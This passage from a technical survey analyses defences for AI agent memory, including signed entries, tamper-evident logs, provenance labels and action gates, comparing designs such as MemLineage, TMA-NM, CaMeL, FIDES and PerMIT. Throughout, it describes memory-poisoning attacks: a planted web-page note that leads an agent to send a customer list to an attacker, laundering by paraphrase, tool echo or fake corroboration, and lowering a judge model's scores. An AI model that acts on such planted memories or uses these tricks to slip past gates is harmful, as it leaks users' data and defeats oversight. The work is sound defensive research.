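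If the attacker also rolls back the log, a consistency check will reveal the rollback as long as the verifier kept a more recent root out of the attacker's reach. MemLineage checkpoints the root after every fixed number of entries, but it anchors the root on the machine that runs the agent. Sending checkpoints to another machine or organisation would give much better protection, though entries added since the last checkpoint could still disappear undetected.

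In a replay attack, an attacker copies a genuine entry to a place where it can do harm. For example, they might copy "the user approves this supplier's invoices" from one customer's memory into another's. SMSR's tag covers the session and the time, so the attacker can't relabel the entry, but an exact copy remains valid wherever the same key is in use. With MemLineage, software can recognise duplicates by their entry IDs and random numbers if it keeps track of the ones it has seen. A log does little against replay between stores. A better remedy is to include the intended user and store in the signed fields and check them against the actual user and store at every read.

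### Stolen keys and compromised machines

An attacker with a stolen key can write new entries that pass every check. Sharma recommends keeping the key in a secrets manager or a hardware security module, a device that computes tags without releasing the key. He suggests changing keys every 30 to 90 days, or at least every seven days to limit the damage from a compromised signing service.

In SMSR, however, changing the key invalidates all earlier memories. An agent on the weekly schedule would never remember anything older than a week. The operator could re-tag the old entries under the new key, but that would also give a new tag to any poisoned entries among them.

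A log with outside checkpoints handles key theft better than signatures alone. The thief can sign new entries but can't insert them under a root that somebody else already holds. Once the operator knows roughly when the theft happened, they can keep everything logged before the last checkpoint known to predate it.

An attacker who controls the host can request tags from the signing service or turn off verification, without stealing the key. A hardware module prevents the key from leaving but still computes tags for any program with permission to use it. Ouyang and Hou exclude both stolen keys and host compromise from the attacks that MemLineage is meant to withstand. Checkpoints kept outside the host preserve evidence of what the memory contained before the break-in, but they can't show that anything written afterwards is genuine.

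### What the cryptography is good for

Within those limits, the checks are useful against attackers who write directly to a memory database. Sharma lists ways they might do this: badly configured cloud storage, a stolen backup with permission to add records, or SQL injection, in which the attacker slips database commands into an input field. A tag stops all of these, however plausible the inserted text is, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. A content filter could miss the inserted text because it has to judge the text itself, and a convincing false policy looks much like a real one.

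Shared stores such as AgentCore's also benefit if each writer has its own key. A single server-wide key, as in SMSR, can't distinguish one agent from another.

Public-key signatures can also be verified after memories move between systems. A company that receives memories from a supplier's agent can verify them with the supplier's public key, and can check an inclusion proof without copying the entire log. With HMAC, the two companies would have to share a secret, and either could then forge entries in the other's name. Sharma leaves signing between agents to future work.

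The strongest argument for signatures and tamper-evident logs may be accountability. After the customer list leaks, a signed record shows which agent wrote the backup note and when, and the agent's operator can't easily deny it. Investigators can then examine what else the agent saved around that time. The record doesn't prevent the leak, but an operator with an ordinary editable database might not be able to establish which agent wrote the note or when.

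AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing memory by user, session, tenant or agent, and verifying what is retrieved from it. Amazon's memory service keeps a history by marking outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, but AWS warns that this history doesn't show whether someone changed a record outside the normal process. For sensitive records, it therefore advises customers to compute an HMAC at each write, recompute it at each read before the content can influence the agent, and treat a mismatch as evidence of alteration.

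This advice is sound, but the claim in the same guidance that verification on reads "catches poisoning attempts" is overstated. Verification catches direct changes to the database but not the backup note.

A companion page, AWS's *Secure agent memory and state*, is more balanced. The fourth of its five maturity levels calls for HMAC checks on every read and requires every route into memory, including tool outputs and messages between agents, to pass through the same validation. AWS says a common mistake is to validate only what arrives through the public interface, while tool outputs and consolidation bypass the checks.

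Consolidation also complicates signing, because a summary consists of new bytes and needs a new tag. The summarising process must be able to obtain that tag even when the summary contains an attacker's lines, as it did in the Bedrock attack.

### Immutable memory

Wright (2025) makes much larger claims in *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents*. He proposes that an agent commit every memory, reasoning step and output to Merkle trees and publish the roots on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. He says the resulting agents "cannot hallucinate, cannot fabricate, and cannot revise history".

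The claim about history is the most convincing. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can't alter a root on a public blockchain, so publishing roots there would expose rollbacks that a locally stored root would not. But the blockchain holds only the roots, so the operator could still lose or withhold the notes.

The claim about fabrication depends on a rule that every output must follow from committed entries. Each entry combines data with a source identifier, a time and the originator's signature, and Wright himself calls this combination a claim. His verification function checks that the entry is in a Merkle tree and that the tree's root is in a block. The backup note would pass, and it would have a real web page as its source, the correct time and the agent's signature. Another rule bars an entry that contradicts the entries it derives from, but the note contradicts nothing. An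 agent that followed these rules could produce a complete, timestamped derivation of the conclusion that the customer list should go to the attacker.

Wright also wants to replace trained networks, including language models, with deterministic machines that reason in formal logic, and his claim about hallucination depends on that replacement. Putting a language model's notes on a blockchain would preserve the notes but wouldn't change how the model reasons.

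His procedure for replacing keys also has a flaw. Each new key comes with a certificate that links it to the old one, but in the paper's formula the new key signs the certificate. Anyone can generate a key and sign a statement that it succeeds somebody else's, so the old key would have to sign the certificate to show that its owner agreed.

Wright accepts that mistakes become permanent. The agent can't delete or edit a committed entry, so a correction has to be a new entry that refers to the old one. A user who discovered the backup note could only add a second note disowning it. Any later search about backups that returned the first note without the second would give the model the attacker's instruction again.

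## How provenance and lineage labels work

A signature can protect a record of where a memory came from, but software has to create that record first. This is easy if the agent copies a web page word for word. If the agent condenses a web page, two emails and an older note into one sentence, the software has to work out which of them the sentence came from and how far to trust the result. Engineers call a record of these sources *lineage*. Most designs for agent memory reduce it to a trust label on each entry. An *action gate*, which is a check outside the model, then reads the label to decide whether a proposed tool call may run.

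### Older rules for trusting data

Kenneth Biba's rule against flows from low-integrity sources to high-integrity objects comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba separated direct sabotage, such as overwriting a file, from indirect sabotage, in which a program goes wrong because it uses data somebody else has corrupted. He wrote that dealing with indirect sabotage requires knowing "both the ultimate source and transfer path" of information each time a program uses it.

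Biba gave every program and file an integrity level and considered several policies. Under the strict one, a program can't read anything below its own level or write to anything above it. This is safe, but a highly trusted agent could never open a web page. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but each read can lower its level:

new level = min( old level, level of the file it read )

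Once an agent's integrity level drops, it can write only to files at or below its new level. An agent under this policy could start out trusted, open a stranger's web page, and from then on write only untrusted notes. Biba proved that information passing through any chain of such reads and writes never ends up at a higher level than it started.

The drawback is that a program's level can only fall, so it can lose the right to modify files it needs, and the only remedy is to restart it. Biba called this "rather disagreeable". In a variant where the levels of files fall too, careless behaviour eventually lowers every program and file to the lowest level anyone has touched. Another variant blocks nothing and just records a "corruption level" for each file, the lowest level of information that could have gone into it. A trust label on an agent's note is similar, because it blocks nothing until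 a gate acts on it.

Biba's *ring* policy lets programs read anything without lowering their integrity level, but makes them responsible for validating what they read. The agents in the case reports worked roughly this way, with a language model as the validator.

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had focused on the secrecy the military wanted and neglected the integrity that businesses need. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which records a meeting that October, summarises their alternative as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes data only through an approved program that keeps it consistent. For example, a bookkeeper can't edit a balance directly but can post an entry that debits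 one account and credits another. Separation of duties prevents one person from completing a sensitive change alone.

Clark and Wilson's model also requires data from outside to pass through an approved procedure that either turns it into valid data or rejects it. This is an early form of *endorsement*, a deliberate, recorded step that raises the trust level of an untrusted value. Without endorsement, a system that can only lower trust labels cannot legitimately use an invoice that arrived by email.

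Louck and other designers of agent memory also draw on the lattice model of information flow that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. The model has a set of classes, a rule for which classes may flow into which, and an operation that combines the classes of several inputs into a class for the result. When the classes stand for integrity, the result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. The model also covers *implicit* flows, in which an input affects the result without being copied into it. For example, if a program writes "urgent" in a log whenever a web page mentions an audit, whoever controls the page controls whether the word appears.

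### Why a query has exact lineage and a summary does not

Suppose a database has one table that lists the server each backup job runs on, and another that lists a contact address for each server. A query for the nightly job's contact returns the operations team's address. Database researchers distinguish two kinds of provenance for this answer. *Where-provenance* is the cell the query copied the value from, here a cell in the contacts table. *Why-provenance* is the set of rows that together produce the answer, here the contacts row and the row that assigns the nightly job to that server.

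The difference matters for security because an attacker who changes the server in the jobs table can change the answer to a different but genuine address without touching the contacts table. The where-provenance would still point to a trustworthy cell.

Software can compute the provenance and lineage of a database query's result exactly because a query consists of a few operations with fixed definitions. A filter keeps certain rows, a join pairs rows that match, and a projection drops columns. The database can attach an identifier to each input row and carry it through every operation. If two different pairs of rows give the same answer, the database can list both pairs. Anyone can check the result by deleting a row and running the query again.

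A language model computes each word of a summary from its entire context, and no step in the calculation records which source a phrase came from. The surrounding software can log exactly what was in the context, which gives a reliable list of possible sources but doesn't identify which of them shaped a given word. Deleting one source and generating the summary again is only a rough test, because the wording can vary from run to run anyway, and if two sources make the same claim, removing either may change nothing.

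*From Agent Traces to Trust* separates what influenced an output from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action "while supporting nothing". Even a perfect record of influence would therefore not show that a memory was justified. The survey also treats how a system produced its provenance records as a separate attribute. That seems right for agent memory, because a log of what entered the context is much better evidence than another model's estimate of what mattered.

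### Marking everything that follows an untrusted read

The simplest way to label a derived memory is to mark it as untrusted if anything untrusted was in the context when the agent wrote it. Security engineers call this mark *taint*. The rule is Biba's low-water mark applied to an agent's session.

MemLineage, from Ouyang and Hou, has a setting called Coarse that tracks which memory entries the agent last retrieved. When the agent writes a new entry, the software records all of those entries as its parents, with full weight. Coarse doesn't estimate which entries influenced the new one, so an attacker can't manipulate that estimate. It captures every parent that the software detected entering the context.

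Whole-session taint also counts many untrusted sources that had nothing to do with the new entry. If a user mentions a new delivery address after the agent has read a hotel's website in the same session, the note with the address becomes untrusted. When the agent retrieves that note next week, it taints whatever the agent writes next, and consolidation mixes it with other entries. This *over-tainting* leads to the outcome Biba described, where everything ends up at the lowest integrity level. The gate then has to block almost every consequential action or ask the user about each one, and people who see constant warnings tend to click through them.

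Ouyang and Hou reduce false blocks by having the gate check each sensitive argument of a tool call. Whole-context taint, by contrast, blocks the call if anything untrusted is in the context. For a payment, a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user can authorise the recipient, but a to-do item from outside can't, even when both are in the model's context. If the agent proposes the attacker's account number and the trusted bill contains a different one, the gate can substitute the number from the bill and retry. In their tests, this preserved 9 of 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, while whole-context taint preserved none.

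### Weighting each parent

MemLineage's other settings try to estimate how much each parent contributed. Every entry has a trust number: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted material, 2 for derived from untrusted material and 3 for external. A higher number is worse. The rule for a new entry c is:

trust(c) = max over parents p of **1**[ w(p, c) > τ ] · trust(p)

The weight w(p, c), between 0 and 1, is the estimated influence of parent p on the new entry, and τ is a threshold. The term in brackets is 1 if the weight exceeds τ and 0 otherwise, so the new entry inherits the worst label among the parents whose weight exceeds τ.

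Suppose the backup note has two parents, the stranger's web page (trust 3, weight 0.5) and a preference the user stated (trust 0, weight 0.9). With a threshold of 0.3, both count and the note gets a 3, because a trusted parent doesn't offset an untrusted one. But if the attacker can lower the page's weight to 0.2, only the user's preference counts and the note gets a 0. Ouyang and Hou call this *edge dilution* and confirmed in their own tests that it works against a threshold of 0.3.

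The weights can come from a second language model that scores each parent's influence. This judge model has to process the attacker's text, which may include an instruction to give a low score. MemLineage passes each parent to the judge as a quoted data value, states that such values are not instructions, and cuts each one to 2,000 characters. Ouyang and Hou accept that some risk remains. The cut also means that any text later on a page is left out of the scoring.

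The other source of weights is *attention*, the numbers inside a model that determine how strongly each part of the text affects the processing of another part. MemLineage would add these up for each parent. Commercial models don't usually expose them, and Ouyang and Hou left testing this method for later.

**Repeated summaries.** A memory may go through many rounds of rewriting. Ouyang and Hou work through a case in which the judge starts out confident and loses 30% of its confidence at each step, so that the weight at step K is 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1). With a threshold of 0.30, the result is:

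| Step | Weight | Above 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | yes |
| 4 | 0.309 | yes |
| 5 | 0.216 | no |

The entry keeps its external label through four rounds of summarising and becomes trusted after the fifth, although it may still contain the attacker's address. A threshold of 0.50 would lose the label at the third step, and one of 0.10 would keep it until the eighth. A higher threshold makes laundering easier because the software ignores more ancestors. On this schedule, any threshold above zero loses the label if the chain is long enough. With the threshold at zero, every parent with a positive score counts, which is close to marking everything.

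These weights are scripted, not measured from a real judge. Each weight compares an entry only with the one just before it, so if every summary stays equally close to its predecessor, there is no obvious reason for the judge's confidence to fall, although Ouyang and Hou call the profile "realistic". With any judge, if an entry has no other tainted parent, one score at or below the threshold removes the label from that entry and everything after it. Longer chains therefore offer more chances for a mistake. MemLineage's formal guarantee covers only chains in which every weight exceeds the threshold.

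If no parent passes, the formula has nothing to take the maximum of, and MemLineage returns "trusted". Ouyang and Hou reason that the system shouldn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence. But an attacker wants that evidence to be missing. An entry also ends up trusted if untrusted text reached the agent by a route the software wasn't recording, because no parent is listed.

A strict setting refuses sensitive actions based on memories without parents. It would also refuse to act on a reminder the user dictated directly, since this has no parent either, unless the user confirms it again or the software links it to an explicit trusted source. A system that can't distinguish "no untrusted parent" from "no record of a parent" will handle one of these cases incorrectly.

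### Three ways to launder a source

Louck argues that a label is unsafe if it depends on anything an attacker can transform, such as a memory's wording or its estimated link to parent memories. An attacker can exploit such labels in three ways.

The backup note is an example of *self-summary*. The agent paraphrased the hostile page, which obscures where the note came from, and any recorded link to the page may be weak or missing.

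A *trusted-tool echo* occurs when a reliable tool returns text that an attacker wrote. A company's support system may be genuine and authenticated, but any customer can open a ticket with instructions on where to send customer lists. If the software trusts everything from the support system, it trusts the ticket too. Denying action when lineage is inconclusive doesn't help, because the ticket really did come from the trusted tool.

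*Manufactured corroboration* exploits systems that treat agreement as evidence. For example, an attacker puts the same false address on several web pages, the agent saves a note from each, and the notes appear to confirm one another.

### Binding the label to the channel

Louck's own design, TMA-NM, uses origin labels, without weights or a threshold. The software sets each label when it writes the entry. Content from the user or an authenticated tool may drive an action, the agent's own notes may inform one, and untrusted outside content may do neither. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, even if the agent rewords it.

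The software labels a tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every argument and memory passed to it was trusted. It doesn't trace data through the tool's internal workings. For example, if a translation service receives a stranger's web page, the translation is labeled untrusted.

The support ticket is a harder case. The user may have asked for "tickets about backups", which is a trusted input, while the attacker's text was already in the support system. The taint rule detects nothing here, so the design depends on somebody having kept the support system off the approved list. That person needs to know both whether the tool is genuine and who can write to the data behind it.

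Trust can rise if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value or if the user authorises the specific action. Louck requires the parties to have separate cryptographic identities and separate administrators and to share no upstream data source. An internal supplier registry and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but several copies of one web page would not. The user's authorisation names the tool, the value and the amount, and the software accepts it only once, so an attacker can't reuse it or switch the payee afterwards. This applies Clark and Wilson's separation of duties to computers instead of clerks.

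The design still needs some lineage tracking, although Louck presents it as an alternative to lineage. When the agent writes the backup note, the channel is "agent", so lowering the note's trust requires a record of its sources. Counting everything in the context as a source brings back over-tainting, and counting only some of it raises the same attribution problem as in MemLineage. Louck acknowledges part of this problem, noting that identifying which retrieved value an agent used requires tracking individual values, and leaves a full solution to future work. The design's main improvement over MemLineage's default is that doubt about a source lowers trust instead of restoring it.

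### Limiting each claim separately

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on consolidation. In its example, a web page contains the line "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup". The consolidating model stores this as a memory that the user's workflow is to resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup. The new sentence contains nothing that a filter would recognise as malicious, but it wrongly attributes the web page's suggestion to the user.

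Their *non-amplification* rule is that summarising may preserve information but may not increase its authority:

auth(q, m) ⪯ min { auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ ∈ supp(q) }

A claim in memory can have no more authority than the least trusted of the original observations that support it. Xu and colleagues use six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A read-only tool call needs support at the external level or above. Navigation needs user history, and purchases, credential changes and other actions with outside effects need a user's confirmation.

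Labeling each claim separately, instead of the whole entry, limits over-tainting. Suppose consolidation produces the memory "run backups at 2 a.m. and send the customer list to this address". The user chose the time, and a web page supplied the address. A single label would have to mark the whole entry as external, so the agent could no longer rely on the time as the user's choice. With separate labels, the time keeps the authority of user history and only the address is marked external, which isn't enough to authorize sending the list there.

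The gate then connects a proposed tool call to the right claims. It first follows any explicit references from the call to stored memories. If there are none, it compares arguments such as recipients, accounts and web addresses with values recorded in the memories' metadata. If several memories match and disagree, the gate keeps them all and uses the lowest level. It ignores the memory's wording, so including the phrase "user-confirmed" in a page does not raise its level. The "trusted tool" level shows which tool sent the data, not whether the data can be trusted. If the tool read something external, its output is also treated as external.

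The only exception is a recorded event that raises a claim's authority. Xu and colleagues call this declassification, though it fits the definition of endorsement. Each event applies to one user, one target and one class of risk, and can include an expiry date or a spending limit.

Like where-provenance, matching on values finds memories that contain the address. But a hostile note might steer the agent towards a genuine address without naming it, as the altered jobs table did in the database example. The gate could then find only the trusted contact record and miss the note that led the agent to choose it. The limits on each endorsement would still help, because a confirmation for a different target or class of risk doesn't authorise sending the customer list.

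### Keeping labels after the task ends

Two designs from 2025 track untrusted data within a single task. In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts values from untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, tracks each value's sources and who may see it, and checks a policy before each tool call. An email can supply an address to the program but can't add a step to it, and the policy can block sending a file to an address that came from an email.

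CaMeL regains some of the exactness of database lineage because its interpreter runs an ordinary program and can follow values from one operation to the next. But it can't follow them inside the model that reads untrusted text. When that model extracts a value from an email, for example, the interpreter can't trace the value to a particular sentence, so the value takes its label from everything the model read.

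FIDES, by Manuel Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual loop of planning and tool calls but labels the data that passes through it for both trustworthiness and secrecy. It can store an untrusted result in a variable and give the planning model only the variable's name, so the result doesn't make the model's context untrusted unless the model reads it. If the model does need to read the contents, its context becomes untrusted, as under the low-water-mark rule, and the policy can block consequential actions from then on.

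Suppose an agent with one of these protections reads the stranger's page and saves the backup note. According to Ouyang and Hou, FIDES erases its labels when a run ends, so unless something else stored the label, the next session loads the note as ordinary text. Louck likewise models both systems as assuming that memory is clean, so that a retrieved note carries no taint, but this is a model of a type of defence, not a test of either system. A developer could treat every memory as untrusted, but then the agent couldn't act on preferences the user really did state.

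The software should save each note's label with the note, in a field that the model can't edit. The label also needs protection from anyone who can write to the database. Ouyang and Hou criticize NeuroTaint, which tracks taint across sessions, because it doesn't protect its labels cryptographically. An intruder could therefore relabel a hostile entry as trusted. MemLineage avoids this by including the trust level in the fields it signs.

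When an agent retrieves a note from memory, the note's label must come with it. MemLineage puts markers around each retrieved entry that give its identifier and trust level. The gate reads these markers instead of relying on the model to identify which memories it used. Ouyang and Hou suggest running FIDES on top of MemLineage, so that FIDES tracks data during the task and MemLineage supplies the labels for retrieved entries.

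When consolidation merges two entries into a new one, the software must separately compute a label for the new entry. Louck combined TMA-NM with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores, and found that the origin labels survived. The labels survived because TMA-NM kept them in a separate append-only record instead of recovering them from Mem0's rewritten text.

Notes stored before labelling began have no labels. Xu and colleagues treat missing metadata as "unknown", which is below the level required even for a read-only tool call, so an agent with two years of unlabelled notes could not base any action on them until somebody established where they came from. MemLineage would reject the same notes because they have no signatures. If an operator got around this by signing them all at once without recording any parents, MemLineage would by default label them all trusted, including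 any that an attacker had planted.

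## What has been proved about agent memory, and on what assumptions

Several papers from 2026 contain proofs about filters, labels and gates for agent memory. One aims to show that a whole class of filters must fail, and the others give guarantees for particular designs. All the proofs concern a simplified agent, so their results apply to a real agent only if its software meets the same assumptions.

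### Filters that look only at content

A common way to protect memory is to inspect the wording of each entry for signs of an attack. Sharma argues that no such filter can come with a guarantee. He represents a filter as a function:

f : M × Q → {0, 1}

The filter f is deterministic and checks only content. It takes a memory and a query, and returns 1 if the memory may enter the model's context and 0 if it may not. According to the theorem, an attacker with unlimited attempts can always find a hostile entry m\* for a target query q\* such that f(m\*, q\*) = 1. One entry that reliably gets through would rule out a useful guarantee, which would put a limit below 100% on the chance of a malicious answer, whatever the attacker does.

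The proof relies on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that retrieval software uses to represent the meaning of texts. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Sharma assumes that for any query and any similarity threshold, some fluent text is at least that similar to the query. This assumption is mild because, if the software embeds queries and memories with the same model, the query's own wording already has the highest possible similarity.

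The later steps are weaker. The attacker adds a false claim to a long text on the right topic. Sharma argues that the claim barely changes the embedding because it makes up so little of the text. That would follow if an embedding were an average over words, but embedding models needn't work that way, and he proves nothing about how they do work. He also assumes that the language model will repeat the claim once it is in the context. In his live test, the undefended agent resisted the claim in 3 of 15 scenarios.

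The most serious gap is that the theorem is worded to cover any deterministic filter that looks only at content, but the proof covers only filters that admit any fluent text on the right topic. The attacker's text passes a similarity threshold, but a filter can apply other criteria. Two counterexamples to the theorem as worded are a filter that rejects everything and one that accepts only sentences on a safe approved list. Both are deterministic and look only at content, and neither lets hostile text through.

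A repaired version would require the filter to be useful as well as safe. Like a signature check, a deterministic content filter can't distinguish a genuine instruction from an attack with the same wording, so it either blocks a genuine memory or admits a hostile one. This argument doesn't depend on any assumption about embeddings, but it doesn't show how many clumsier attacks a content filter would catch.

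Sharma's conclusion that software must record provenance at write time goes beyond what the theorem supports. His own sampling-and-voting component isn't a content filter, and the formula for its guarantee depends on a limit on the number of hostile entries, not on where any entry came from.

### Three theorems about origin labels

Louck extends the argument from content to lineage. The labels have an order of trust, untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted, and a defence D gives each memory one of them. A defence is *malleable* if an attacker can raise a label without the consent of the user or a trusted party:

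D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x), for some memory x and some sequence τ of laundering steps

The three laundering steps, described earlier, are self-summary, trusted-tool echo and manufactured corroboration. The security property is that a memory of untrusted origin cannot authorise a consequential action unless at least k independent trusted parties confirm it, or the user freshly authorises that particular action.

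The insufficiency theorem covers any gate that decides from content, or from a lineage link that depends on content. Such a gate is malleable, and an attacker can make it violate the security property in three steps: untrusted text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on the paraphrase. The necessity theorem is that the property also fails if the software doesn't attach origin labels when it writes to memory. The sufficiency theorem is that origin labels, combined with two independent confirmations or a fresh user authorisation, always preserve the property.

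Louck checked these results with TLC, a program that explores every state a system can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of k = 2. For the sufficiency theorem, TLC examined all 3,270 reachable states and found no violation. This check covers only the small model, and a real agent has far more than three memories.

To go beyond three slots, Louck uses an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break. Here the condition consists of the security property and some bookkeeping, such as a rule that the agent can't have acted on an empty slot. TLC started from every state that satisfies the condition, including states the system could never reach, and tried every possible step. The condition survived each kind of step for a simple reason:

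- *Write* fills only empty slots, so it can't alter a memory the agent has already acted on.
- *Paraphrase* changes the text and the lineage links, and the gate reads neither.
- *Elevate*, which raises a memory's authority, requires two independent trusted parties.
- *Act* happens only when the security property holds for the memory in question.

None of these reasons depends on the number of slots or sessions, so Louck argues that the guarantee holds for any number. TLC checked the individual steps within the small model, and Louck extends the result to larger memories by a hand-written argument. That argument is convincing because the steps are simple, but a fully mechanised proof remains future work.

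The simplicity also limits what the sufficiency theorem adds. The condition for acting is the security property itself, so the gate is safe almost by definition. The more useful result is a list of what an attacker would have to do to get past the gate: forge an origin label, compromise two independent confirming parties, or take over the channel through which the user gives authorisation.

The other two theorems have the same gap as Sharma's. A gate that refuses every consequential action, or asks the user to authorise each one, satisfies the security property without looking at origins. Origin labels are therefore not necessary for safety alone. They matter when the agent also has to do useful work without constant approvals, and the formal property doesn't include usefulness. Louck does limit the necessity claim to the model, and the check establishes only that this design fails without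 its labels.

### From the model to a working gate

In TMA-NM, Louck's own system, the gate handles a proposed action as follows:

1. Identify the value that matters for security, such as the recipient of an email.
2. Find the retrieved memories of untrusted origin that push the agent towards that value.
3. If there are none, allow the action.
4. If at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value, allow it.
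5. If the user has authorised this action, use up the authorisation and allow it.
6. Otherwise, refuse.

Step 3 can let attacks through. If the software fails to connect the backup note with the address in the email, it finds no untrusted memory and allows the email. An attacker could try to cause this by splitting the address across several notes for the agent to assemble. The formal model avoids the problem because it always records which slot the agent acted on. As a future remedy, Louck suggests attaching an unforgeable token to each value, so that its authority stays with it as the agent works.

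Step 3 also weakens the protection against compromised tools. Louck presents the two-party rule as a way to limit the damage from any single compromised channel. But the rule applies only to values from untrusted memories, and a value from an approved tool can trigger an action without a prompt. If an attacker takes over the company's supplier registry and it is an approved tool, a false account number from it passes at step 3 without a second confirmation.

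For untrusted values, the rule works as long as the parties are independent. Louck tested this by having compromised parties vouch for a malicious value. No attack succeeded with one compromised party. With two independent compromised parties, 67% of attacks succeeded at a threshold of two and none at a threshold of three. With two that shared a data source, 67% succeeded when the software counted them separately, and none when it detected the shared source and counted them as one. An operator therefore needs to know which services share a supplier, and services don't always disclose this.

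TMA-NM also keeps a tamper-evident log of its decisions. The log helps with investigations, but the security proof does not use it. The guarantee covers only consequential actions, so a false memory can still distort an ordinary answer.

### Sleeper channels

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studies attacks in which untrusted text arrives through one route and takes effect later through another. In between, the text can survive as a memory, a skill, a scheduled job or a file change. In the paper's main example, a stranger emails OpenClaw's owner a tip about a "daily health-check" and includes a web address. The agent saves a note about it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email, and the agent schedules a job that reports to that address. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but this rule doesn't stop the attack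 because the owner asked for the job.

OpenClaw warns the model about untrusted content, but the warning is only more text in the context. When Maloyan and Namiot gave a model the warning, the note and the owner's request, it produced a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. They therefore put their gate outside the model. It uses this rule for an action α:

Allow(α) ⇔ kind(α) ∈ C ∧ wf(α) ∧ ( Π_α ⊆ T ∨ attest(α) )

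C is a fixed list of consequential kinds of action, and the gate blocks anything else that changes the state of the system. The condition wf(α) holds if the software can identify the source of everything that contributed to the action. Π_α is the set of those sources, and T is the set of sources the owner trusts. attest(α) means that the owner has approved this exact action. The gate blocks the health-check job because the stranger's email is among its sources and the owner hasn't approved the job with that address in it.

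Their theorem is that every action the gate allows either comes entirely from trusted sources or has a fresh approval from the owner for exactly that action. It rests on seven assumptions. Three concern the agent's software:

- Every read and write passes through a checkpoint.
- The model can't edit source labels.
- The software either lists everything that contributed to an action or refuses it.

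The other four assumptions are about approvals. Each approval must arrive through a channel the model can't write to, carry a signature or similar proof that nobody can forge, and work only once. A hash ties each approval to an action, and it must be infeasible in practice to find two actions with the same hash.

The theorem follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the practical question is whether an agent can satisfy them. Maloyan and Namiot define ten checkpoints and have built five, which cover incoming messages, memory writes, memory retrieval, tool calls and scheduling. They haven't built the ones for creating skills, loading skills, running shell commands, writing files or sending data over the network. Thirteen of their 42 tests confirm that the lines of OpenClaw code they cite exist, but this doesn't rule out other routes into memory. They state the assumptions about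 approvals without checking them against OpenClaw's code. They also accept that a skill could act without passing any checkpoint, so the agent needs to run in a sandbox.

Everything that has appeared in the model's context since the session began counts as a contributor, so once the agent reads one stranger's email, every later consequential action in that session needs the owner's approval. This is the over-tainting problem again. However, the gate blocks an action when a contributor has no recorded provenance, which MemLineage does not do by default.

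### Keeping untrusted memories out of the model's sight

The gates above let the model read untrusted memories and then check what it tries to do. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also restricts what the model can read. It splits the agent into a *protected model*, which plans the work and calls tools but can't read untrusted memories, and a *quarantined reader*. The reader is a second language model that can search and summarise those memories but has no access to tools. The design resembles CaMeL's, but PerMIT applies it to memory that lasts between sessions, and the protected model can revise its plan as it learns more.

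The software treats only what the user types and exact values the user has confirmed as trusted. All tool outputs, including error messages, are untrusted, and so is text the user pastes. When the protected model searches untrusted memory, it gets a *handle*, a meaningless name such as h₃ that stands for the result. An empty search returns the same kind of handle as a successful one, so the reply gives the model no information.

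PerMIT would handle the backup note as follows. The software stores the stranger's web page as untrusted when the agent fetches it. The protected model asks the reader for a summary and receives a handle, while the summary goes into untrusted memory. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and a search returns another handle. The model hasn't read the attacker's instruction, so its plan still depends only on what the user typed. It can ask the software to show the user the note without reading it.

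If the model needs to read the note, it asks the user for confirmation. The confirmation gate shows the user the exact text, where it came from and how the model would use it. If the user rejects the request, the model receives no information about the content. If the user accepts, the software makes a new, confirmed copy that the model can read and leaves the original untrusted. Permission to read the note doesn't cover using its values in a sensitive tool, so emailing anything to the attacker's address would require another confirmation.

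Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. *Action Integrity* concerns the values that reach sensitive tools. For every sensitive call t(v₁, …, vₙ) and every argument vᵢ:

vᵢ ∈ Typed, or (vᵢ, t) ∈ Confirmed

This means the user either typed that exact value or confirmed it for that exact tool. To conclude that the user wanted the value used with that tool, Jiang and colleagues also assume that people approve only what they intend.

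The theorem doesn't cover the decision to call the tool or the choice among already acceptable values. For example, if the user types a spammer's address while asking the agent to block it, the agent could by default email that address later without confirmation, because the user typed it. An optional setting requires confirmation the first time each sensitive tool uses a typed value.

*Reasoning Integrity* compares two runs of the agent, ρ₁ and ρ₂, whose untrusted memories may be completely different:

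DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the *display transcript*, a record of all untrusted content the software showed the user and every decision the user made. Beh is the agent's behaviour, including its tool calls and replies. Suppose one agent's memory contains the backup note and another's contains a recipe in its place. Both agents behave identically if their users see the same things and make the same decisions, and if the runs begin in the same state and have the same typed input, random choices, schedule and number of steps.

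It follows that an attacker can influence the agent only by changing something on the user's screen. The theorem doesn't prevent such an attack, and the user may not notice the change. Reasoning Integrity would hold even for a user who accepted every request, because the acceptances are part of the transcript. The theorem also doesn't cover timing, such as a search that takes longer when memory contains a certain entry.

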